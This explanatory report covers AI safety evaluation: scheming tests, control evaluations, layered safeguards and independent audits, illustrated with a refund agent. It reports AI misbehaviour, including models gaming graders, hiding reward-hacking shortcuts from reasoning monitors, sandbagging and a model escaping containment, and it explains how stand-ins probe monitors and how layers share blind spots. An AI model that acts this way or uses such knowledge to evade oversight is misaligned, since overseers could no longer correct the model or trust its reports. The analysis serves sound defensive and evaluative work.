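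According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, models that recognised a test sometimes acted more safely and sometimes less safely, for example when a model concluded that it should pass a test of its ability to deceive. An obvious test can therefore make a model seem either safer or more dangerous than it is.

Google also tried to get a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to sabotage safety monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Training that rewards high grades can teach a model to exploit the grader without teaching it to interfere with a monitor. The attempts to game grading are therefore a reason not to treat the lack of sabotage as proof that the model behaves well in general.

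Other testers simulate the work that models do inside AI companies. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes simulations of models helping with safety research, where misbehaviour could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. In July 2026, Anthropic described simulations with models from six developers and distinguished two kinds of failure. In "harmful compliance", the model follows a harmful request. In "agentic misalignment", it acts on a motivation of its own, against the user's instructions. If the refund agent rejects valid claims because a manager told it to, that is little evidence of what it would do unasked.

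Testers can also look for signs of bad intentions or test awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but training can make that reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's results from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (earning a high grade through an unintended shortcut) rose by 26% in the model's solutions. Words about such shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning, so a tester who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

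### What the safeguards would stop

A control evaluation assumes that the model misbehaves and measures how much harm the safeguards would prevent. *Safety Cases*, an online guide to AI safety methods, contrasts this with a test of human misuse, in which the red team plays a malicious outside user. In a control evaluation, the red team instructs or retrains the model to try to cause harm, then observes how far the model gets.

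The refund agent would already be inside the shop's systems, with a credential and access to order records. The table shows how the shop might set up the test.

| Part of the evaluation | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Assumed abilities and knowledge | The agent can write convincing case notes and knows that a monitor exists, but not which refunds a clerk will review |
| Fixed safeguards | The $100 limit, the monitor, the clerk's review and the means of halting the agent, all with their live settings |
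| Stand-in for the model | A copy of the agent that tries to pay out as many undeserved refunds as possible |
| Harm | Money lost in a simulated week |
| Useful work | Valid refunds that the ordinary agent completes within a day |
| Conclusion | A limit on losses from a model no more able or better informed than the stand-in |

Engineers must not change the safeguards during the test. If they repair one afterwards, the red team has to make a new round of attempts, as with the refund limit.

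Suppose the red team runs 50 simulated weeks. With only the $100 limit, the stand-in takes an average of $9,000 a week. With all the safeguards, it takes an average of $600 and never more than $2,000. If the weeks are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of weeks with losses above $2,000 is 5.8%. The shop then runs the ordinary agent on the same kinds of claims. Adding the monitor and the clerk lowers the share of valid refunds it completes within a day from 99% to 96%.

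The shop now has to decide whether the extra protection is worth making about three more honest customers in every hundred wait.

The $600 is an estimate of what the shop would lose if the agent misbehaved as the stand-in did. The evaluation doesn't measure how likely that is, but its result depends much less on test awareness. The red team wants the stand-in to misbehave, so nobody treats its good behaviour as evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

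*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments typically used in safety cases for advanced AI. These are that the model lacks dangerous capabilities (inability), that it is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment), and that safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model (control). Tests of inclination support the alignment argument, while control evaluations support the control argument. A developer with both kinds of evidence has some protection against a mistake in either.

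### When the stand-in is too weak

The main objection to control evaluations is that the real model may be better at causing harm than whoever or whatever takes its place in the test. A human red team might work more slowly than the model and overlook options that it would find. A copy of the model might make a poor attempt because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. Or the model might conceal its abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In each case, the test would underestimate the harm the real model could cause.

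Testers can give the stand-in model advantages that the real model wouldn't have. They can retrain it so that it no longer refuses, tell it more about the safeguards, and give it extra attempts with feedback after each one. If losses still stay low, the real model would have to be considerably more capable than the stand-in to cause larger ones.

The red team can also measure how much each advantage matters. If telling the stand-in which refunds the clerk reviews raises the average loss from $600 to $700, the shop's protection barely depends on keeping that information secret. If the loss rises to $5,000, the shop should either assume that the agent could learn the information or change the safeguards. The $9,000 loss with only the limit in place confirms that the stand-in is a capable attacker.

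This reply works best when testers can compare the red team's abilities with the model's. It becomes less convincing as models outperform red teams at the relevant tasks, because nobody knows how many advantages would make up for an ability the red team lacks. Cautious evaluators therefore state the level of ability they assumed, and the developer needs a new evaluation for any model that exceeds it.

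Real incidents can provide some evidence that doesn't rely on a stand-in. In July 2026, OpenAI described testing new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had taken actions its developers didn't want. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. The model had misbehaved without a red team's involvement, but the replay, like any fixed test set, covered only known behaviour.

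### What developers commit themselves to show

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks associated with a model of "High" capability before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. These matter if a model might act against its safeguards, because such a model could cause harm inside the company before any customer used it.

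A company can promise sufficient safeguards without saying what evidence would show that they are sufficient. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based partly on practices in aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10% means a framework barely acknowledges a point, and 25% means it partly addresses the point.

| Kind of measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
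|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | 0% | 74% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 10% | 40% |
| Assurance against loss of control | 0% | 30% |

OpenAI received the 30%, and no other company scored above 22%. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less, and the median was 6%.

OpenAI earned part of its score by listing conditions that its assurance should establish, such as that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues point out that these are goals for behaviour rather than measurable thresholds. A measurable threshold for the refund agent might be "the stand-in takes more than $2,000 in no more than 6% of simulated weeks".

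Ten of the frameworks scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions behind their assurance. This omission is serious for control evaluations because an outsider can't tell which models the result covers without knowing what the stand-in could do and what information it had about the safeguards.

The scores measure published commitments, not companies' actual practices. A developer could run careful control evaluations without promising to, or make detailed promises and break them. The scoring also involved judgement, and Anthropic has since replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The low scores are therefore better evidence that companies had published few commitments outsiders could hold them to than that their safeguards would fail.

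Developers have published more since then. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) called the company's approach to misalignment risk "exploratory". Eleven months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had separate sections on AI control, loss of control and alignment, and a section on the key assumptions of its loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers some internal uses of models where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

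Anthropic had already attempted a fuller argument in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, which considers several routes to sabotage, the monitoring that might catch it, and whether the conclusions apply to newer models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how one such argument combined findings about a model's alignment with evidence about monitoring. That argument consists of a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones, and someone still has to judge whether together they are enough to show that the model is safe.

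Full safety cases remain a goal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

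### Containing and halting a model

Some safeguards should work whatever the model tries to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Testers can check separately that the model is disconnected and that the automatic stop works, without predicting the model's intentions.

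OpenAI also has a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to stop output if the system itself goes down, so models should not keep running without supervision. An earlier stop mechanism failed during an incident in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026).

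The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system has decided to intervene. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out $90 every minute. The monitor raises an alarm after ten minutes, a manager takes another 20 to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds. The shop loses about $2,750. A faster switch would save at most about $50 of that, while a monitor that raised the alarm after one minute would save $810.

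Monitoring is also harder to get right than the switch. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in one leading company's monitoring of its own AI agents. A test that only times the switch would miss such gaps. The shop should therefore run unannounced drills in which a stand-in misbehaves and timing starts at its first improper refund. A separate drill should disconnect the halting system and check that the refunds stop.

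## Where controls, guardrails and permissions overlap

An organization that lists its controls, guardrails and permissions separately will probably list some mechanisms more than once, because the three terms describe different aspects of a mechanism. "Control" refers to the outcome it should secure, "guardrail" to what it checks, and "permission" to the authority it grants. One mechanism can be all three, and it then needs a different test for each aspect.

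### One classifier under three names

Suppose the shop's supervisor spends too much time on refunds between $100 and $200, so the shop hands these decisions to a classifier. When the agent requests a refund that would bring an order's refund total into this range, the refund service sends the classifier the customer's claim, the order record and any photos. If the classifier approves, the service pays. Anything above $200 still goes to the supervisor.

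The shop first has to rewrite its control objective, which required a supervisor's approval for everything above $100. Since a classifier will make some mistakes, the new objective might be "The shop pays no more than 15% of invalid claims in this range". The classifier is a control because it serves that objective. To test it as a control, the tester counts the invalid claims the shop pays, including any it pays through a route that skips the classifier.

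The classifier is also a guardrail, because it checks the content of a claim. To test it as a guardrail, the tester needs claims already known to be valid or invalid. Suppose the classifier approves 60 of 600 invalid claims, a miss rate of 10%, and rejects 12 of 600 valid ones, a false-block rate of 2%.

Finally, the classifier is part of the permission model, because its approval lets the agent spend money that it otherwise couldn't. Strictly, the permission is a rule in the refund service, and the classifier's approval is one of its conditions. To test the permission, the tester requests a $150 refund with no approval, with an approval for a different order, and with an approval that the service has already used. No money should move in any of these cases, however convincing the claim is.

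A good test result for one safeguard can hide a bad result for another. Even if the refund service refuses all 300 requests that lack a valid approval, the shop still pays the 10% of invalid claims that the classifier wrongly approves. A perfect classifier wouldn't protect the shop if the service accepted requests that the classifier never received.

The names also depend on how the shop connects the classifier. If the service pays refunds first and the classifier only flags doubtful ones for a clerk, the classifier no longer affects what the agent may do. It is then a detective control, even though the software and its miss rate are the same.

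### Eight mechanisms compared

The table compares eight mechanisms from the refund example using the same questions. The fifth column uses the three sources of trouble a tester may assume: an accident, an attacker or the model itself.

| Mechanism | Enforcement point | Basis of decision | Names that fit | Source of failure addressed | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | None outside the model | Model | Control, guardrail | Attacker | Similar harmful and harmless requests |
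| Input filter | Harness, before the model reads an email | Rule or model | Control, guardrail | Attacker | Labelled emails, then attacks that adapt |
| Output filter | Harness, before a reply goes out | Rule or model | Control, guardrail | Accident, attacker, model | Labelled exchanges |
| Refund limit | Refund service | Rule | Control, guardrail, permission | Accident, attacker, model | Amounts around the limit, by every route |
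| Sandbox | Operating system or network | Rule | Control, permission | Accident, attacker, model | Attempts to reach forbidden files and addresses |
| Human approval | Refund service | Person | Control, guardrail, permission | Accident, attacker, model | Planted improper requests; altered or reused approvals |
| Classifier approval | Refund service | Model | Control, guardrail, permission | Accident, attacker, model | Labelled claims; missing, altered or reused approvals |
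| Log review | None, because the money has gone | Rule, model or person | Control | Any of the three, after the event | Planted bad refunds, timed until somebody acts |

Every mechanism in the table is a control, so that label alone is little help in deciding how to test one. The enforcement point and the basis of decision are more useful. A few well-chosen attempts can test a fixed rule, but testing decisions made by a model or a person takes a larger sample. If the mechanism also has an enforcement point, the tester has to check separately that nothing passes that point without a decision.

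A supervisor who checks refunds is a guardrail under the definition used here, though few people would call her one. She holds the same position in the system as the classifier, but only she might notice that three similar claims have arrived this week and ask why.

### How published schemes sort the same mechanisms

NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, groups controls into families by subject, such as access control or audit. NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt parts of the catalogue to a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. The overlays are optional, and NIST describes them as a starting point.

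The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). According to the Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, each control has a "type" that shows whether it is specific to AI or shared with cloud computing. The type doesn't separate guardrails from permissions.

The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues sorts controls by where they act on the path from risk to harm. It deals separately with four governance practices that organisations carry out: attribution (tracing an outcome to those responsible), authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

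None of these schemes is about refund agents, so the matches below are approximate. The NIST column uses controls that NIST has proposed for its first overlay.

| Mechanism | NIST | AI Controls Matrix | Multi-agent framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | No close match | Agents Security Boundaries (AIS-11) | Prevention |
| Input filter | Information Input Validation (SI-10) | Input Validation (AIS-09) | Prevention |
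| Output filter | Information Output Filtering (SI-15) | Output Validation (AIS-10) | Prevention |
| Refund limit | Access Enforcement (AC-03) | Authorization Mechanisms (IAM-15) | Authorisation |
| Sandbox | Process Isolation (SC-39) | AI Sandboxing (AIS-13) | Prevention |
| Human approval | No close match | Human Supervision (GRC-15) | Oversight |
| Classifier approval | AC-03 and SI-10 | IAM-15 and AIS-10 | Authorisation and prevention |
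| Log review | Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting (AU-06) | Input and Output Monitoring (LOG-15, LOG-16) | Recovery |

All three schemes categorize filters separately from rules about authority, which supports the distinction between guardrails and permissions, although none uses "guardrail" as a main heading. Classifier approval falls into two categories in each scheme.

They differ most on human approval. The matrix puts it under governance, while Reid and colleagues put it under oversight. NIST's own documents vary in where they put it. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a separate guide to AI and cybersecurity, sorts measures for agents by function. It puts transaction limits and extra approval for sensitive operations under "Govern", but confirmation of high-risk actions under "Protect", along with output filtering.

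Controls also don't map neatly from one scheme to another. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches SP 800-53's Account Management control with 11 entries in an earlier version of the matrix, and Access Enforcement with three, each from a different domain. The number of entries an organisation satisfies is therefore a poor measure of how many separate protections it has.

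### The unfinished NIST overlays

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS, after an executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI development. By then, the project had released a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline (January 2026), but no full draft of any overlay.

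In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. The volume on agents comes last, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

The outline covers predictive AI, using equipment failure prediction and job applicant screening as examples. It assumes that an organisation already applies NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. Most of the proposed AI controls are still only listed by name. The guidance on least privilege is fuller, applying it to AI agents as well as people and suggesting separate identities for automated services.

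The shop might eventually need two overlays for one refund. NIST counts classification services as predictive AI, so the approval classifier could fall under the predictive AI overlay, while the agent that requests the refund belongs under the agent overlay. NIST expects organisations to combine overlays in such cases, but until it publishes the agent overlay, the shop has to choose its own controls for the connection between the classifier and the agent.

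The outline also links each control to NIST's 2025 list of attacks on AI. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of the list, which focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST will probably have to revise the links before it completes the overlays.

### Gaps in the other two schemes

The AI Controls Matrix is much further along, but some of its audit steps don't test what the control requires. Control IAM-18 requires organisations to restrict each agent to the tools it needs. For this control, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives five steps about consent preferences, identity records, activity logs and anonymisation. An auditor could complete all five without learning which tools the agent can use. The steps seem to belong to a different control, which may be an editing mistake. The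 steps for sandboxing are far better, and include reviewing penetration tests and records of attempts to gain extra privileges.

The Cloud Security Alliance's companion guide for companies that build models, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), describes refusals and output filtering as the "first line of security boundary enforcement" for agents. An output filter can run outside the model, but a trained refusal depends on the model that the boundary is supposed to contain. If the shop filed its refusal tests under "agent boundaries", a reader might mistake evidence about the model's behaviour for evidence that something outside the model would stop it.

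Reid and colleagues focus on who can apply a control. They distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. They warn that a system built for human customers can change category without any decision by its owner, because a customer may start using an agent. The shop can still enforce its refund limit when a customer's shopping agent writes in, but it can't restrict that agent's tools or read its logs. The framework doesn't list every control and treats single-agent failures as background, so the shop would still need one of the other schemes.

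### Counting one layer twice

When one safeguard has several names, it is easy to overestimate protection. Bregkou reports no gap between the matrix and ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, on 145 of the 247 objectives, so a shop that advertises compliance with both is describing many of the same measures twice. The shop's risk register might also list the refund classifier as a guardrail, an approval step and a condition of a permission. All three entries refer to the same classifier, which misses 10% of invalid claims.

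Two separate mechanisms can also provide less protection than you would expect from testing each one alone. Suppose the email filter and the classifier each miss 10% of fraudulent claims. If their misses are independent, 1% of these claims get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same claims, 10% get past both, the same as with either mechanism alone.

In general, if two layers have miss rates *a* and *b*, their joint miss rate *J* lies within these bounds:

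max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The upper bound holds because a claim that gets past both layers must be among the misses of each. The lower bound is zero unless the two rates add up to more than 100%, when some of the misses have to overlap. For *n* layers with miss rates *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the bounds are:

max(0, *m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ)

Three layers that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent. Without evidence of independence, an organization can claim only that the layers together miss no more than 10%.

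Even a modest overlap matters. If *ρ* is the correlation between the misses of two layers, then:

*J* = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If two layers each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, both layers miss 2.8% of cases, almost three times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

The bounds also show when a layer shouldn't count. The refund limit never stops a false claim for $60, so its miss rate for such claims is 100%. With *a* = 1, both bounds equal *b*, so the joint miss rate is the filter's miss rate. Both layers count against a fraudulent request for $500, but only the filter counts against one for $60.

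Extra layers can also block more honest customers. If two layers each stop 1% of valid claims, together they stop between 1% and 2%. A second layer that misses the same frauds as the first but blocks different honest customers makes the service worse without stopping any more fraud.

### Testing for shared failures

To measure the overlap, the tester sends every planted claim to both layers and records both answers. The shop can't get this information from normal operation, because the classifier never receives the claims that the filter stops. Suppose the tester plants 1,000 fraudulent claims, with these results:

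| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter catches | 867 | 33 | 900 |
| Filter misses | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the filter and classifier failed independently, about 10 claims would get past both. In fact 67 do, so the joint miss rate is 6.7% (Wilson interval 5.3% to 8.4%). The classifier misses 67% of the claims that get past the filter and only 3.7% of the others. In use, it would receive only the claims that got past the filter, so its overall miss rate of 10% greatly overstates how much protection it adds.

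Sorting the claims by type can help explain the overlap. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims quote a made-up promise from a shop employee, and each layer misses 82 of these. If the layers' mistakes on such claims were independent, both would miss 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67%, of them, which accounts for all 67 shared misses. The filter and the classifier might share no code or training data and still miss many of the same claims. A fraudster who discovers the trick would get past both about two times in three.

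Layers may also share parts. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with the same base model, training or prompt may have the same blind spots. They cite an evaluation by Kim et al. of more than 350 language models, in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. This figure covers only cases in which both models were wrong, so it isn't a joint miss rate. It is more relevant to agents that vote on open questions than to yes-or-no approvals, where two approvers that are both wrong always agree.

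Reid and colleagues recommend checking which agents share a model and considering a mix of models. The shop can check whether a different model helps by repeating the test on the same 1,000 claims and counting the shared misses again. Planting only 100 claims would be too small a test to settle this, because even if the tester found no shared misses, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

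Some shared parts are outside the models. The refund service, the classifier and the log reviewer may all rely on the order record to identify the customer. The tester can put the wrong name on a test order and see which layers detect the error. If none does, the shop's three layers of protection against false claims don't protect it against a false record.

### Which evidence carries over

A test supports a claim only if it could have exposed the failures that the claim rules out. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, builds a similar rule into a proposed system for engineering work by AI agents. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties that it can establish. Call the properties that a claim *c* requires Req(*c*), and those that its passing evidence can establish Est(*c*). The evidence is sufficient only if:

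Req(*c*) ⊆ Est(*c*)

The rule also requires that no evidence about the claim shows a failure. A software test can't establish that a person with authority approved an action, and a log can show what happened without showing that the result was acceptable. Koch doesn't claim that the system has improved results in practice, but the rule is useful without the software.

The shop says it pays no more than 15% of invalid refund claims between $100 and $200. This is true only if the refund policy correctly defines which claims are invalid, the classifier recognises them often enough, and the refund service refuses to pay without the classifier's approval. The 300 refused requests establish only the last of these conditions.

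Tests can prove that a limit is enforced without proving that the policy is good. A perfect limit prevents every action the policy forbids, but it prevents all harm to the shop only if the policy forbids every harmful action. Split refunds were harmful, but the shop's original cap didn't forbid them, so no number of successful enforcement tests could have revealed the problem.

A filter's low error rate doesn't show that an action is impossible, because a fraudster can keep trying until one attempt gets through. To claim that the agent can't make a payment, the shop needs evidence that an enforcement point blocks payments on every route the agent can use.

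The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose the shop receives 50 invalid claims a month, each for $150 and on a different order. With a miss rate of 10%, the classifier lets through five on average, which costs the shop $750. The shop can't use the miss rate to estimate how much it would lose to a fraudster who learned to deceive the classifier every time. But if it has proof that the service never pays more than $200 on an order without the supervisor's approval, it knows that the loss on 50 orders can't exceed $10,000 without that approval.

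A failed test of one control often applies to other controls more readily than a passed test does. If a tester gets the service to pay $150 without approval, the permission rule has failed, and the classifier's miss rate no longer describes what happens on that route. Under Koch's rule, the 300 earlier refusals can't outweigh that payment.

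## Who does the testing, with what access, and how long a result holds

The shop's own engineers planned and ran the 300 refund attempts. If one attempt had succeeded a week before the launch, they might have been tempted to blame the test and run it again. A payment provider that relies on the result needs to know who ran the test, what they could examine, whether they were free to report a failure, and whether the shop still runs the release they tested.

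### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Independence | Access | Usual scope | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Weak, because its managers want to launch the product | Code, logs, live settings and colleagues | Controls it built or maintains | The company decides |
| Internal audit | Reports to the board, but the company pays for it | In principle, everything | Any control in the company, including decisions by management | Usually reports to the board, not the public |
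| Outside evaluator | A separate organisation that often needs the company's permission to do its work | Whatever the two sides agree | A model, a safeguard or a type of risk | Often may publish, subject to redactions |
| Accredited auditor | A separate firm, paid by the client, whose competence and impartiality an accreditation body checks | Records, staff and samples relevant to a standard | The requirements of that standard | The certificate is usually public, but the client often controls the full report |

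More independent testers tend to have less access. The shop's engineers may already know that an old script can still issue refunds. An outside evaluator might need a week to find the script but would have less reason to leave it out of the report. The shop can use both, for instance by having its engineers test every release and an outsider repeat a sample of the tests.

### Choices in setting up an internal audit

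Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers they examine can't easily suppress a finding. Listed companies and financial firms commonly have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that most assurance at the leading AI developers covered particular models or information security. They found little evidence that it extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

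A company setting up internal audit must first choose its scope. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. In the shop, the three audits might check, in turn, whether the agent decides refunds correctly, whether the log captures every payment, and whether the sales director can raise the $100 limit to meet a target.

Model audits test the source of the danger directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. System audits last longer, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and most durable, because a company rarely changes who may approve what. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and governance can also fail quickly. If the supervisor who receives the refund alarms leaves and nobody takes over,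 the alarms go unread even though the written procedure is still correct.

The second choice is who does the auditing. Using employees keeps sensitive information inside the company, but they may hesitate to criticise their colleagues. An outside firm is more independent, but the company has to share that information with it. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists and controls what each can see.

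The company must also decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, developers would release about three models between annual audits. The paper therefore supports auditing different subjects at different frequencies. For example, a company might test its filters continuously and review its board committees once a year.

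The last choice is what information the auditors can use. They can judge design effectiveness from policies and control designs, but to judge operating effectiveness they also need incident records, interviews, logs and perhaps the code.

### Four levels of assurance

Even a thorough internal audit usually ends with a report to the board, so outsiders have to trust the board's account of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent auditors with secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments in early 2026 relied on public information and products. Developers who allowed more access usually did so through private contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

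The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a system. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about that system. Brundage and colleagues called this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
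- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also assesses risks across the company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** continues in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and wider coverage of the company's systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company.

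In a first-level audit, the auditor might spend two weeks testing the agent the shop provides, using the shop's logs, and conclude that this agent kept to its refund limit. In a second-level audit, the auditor might compare the logs with the payment provider's records and find out who can change the limit. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the shop had no second agent on an undisclosed server and that nobody had edited the logs. The auditor would need to keep checking for as long as the conclusion was meant to hold.

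Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The example suggests one technical reason: proving a company has hidden nothing is much harder than checking what it has disclosed. Another is that auditors may need information a developer can't safely share. The paper suggests new techniques, such as having an AI system analyse the secret material and summarise it for the auditors, who would then need grounds to trust that system. Organisationally, the field needs many more auditors, credible oversight of them and clear rules on liability.

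A higher level means that the audit's conclusions rest on stronger evidence, not that the company is safer. An AAL-2 audit could provide good evidence that a company's controls are poor, while an AAL-1 audit could give a safe company a favourable report based on much weaker evidence.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic has since widened access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that the company had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*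 (2026).

The case for putting evaluators inside a company is that some problems arise before a model's release or outside the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover all uses of the model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model shortly before release cannot test for harm during that earlier internal use or check what the monitors cover.

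In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was therefore able to publish a finding that complicated Anthropic's reassuring conclusion.

The second result is harder for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

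The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She declined to give it to the committee and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". According to her letter, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI.

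The redactions matter more here because, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public gets an independent judgement of the evidence, but other experts, who might have read it differently, can't check that judgement. Redactions were less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the internal use of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

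Payment is another possible source of pressure. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic does pay one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure, because a company can still stop an unpaid evaluator's work by withdrawing access.

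### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each pilot has its own subject and terms.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for further access and may ask for redactions, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

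The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. The public report would leave out even a finding that such a model was deceiving its testers. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot that puts six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their safeguards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual term, under which Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a clerk at the shop told an evaluator that the refund monitor was off every Sunday. The evaluator could publish this if they could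 confirm it from the logs. If the logs were missing and the shop declined to attest to it, the evaluator could report only that refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work, since its results will mostly help OpenAI find and repair faults.

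These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticisms from other safety researchers.

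The narrow scope weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If Apollo finds no attempted subversion, it will have learned little about the rest of that model's training or about other models.

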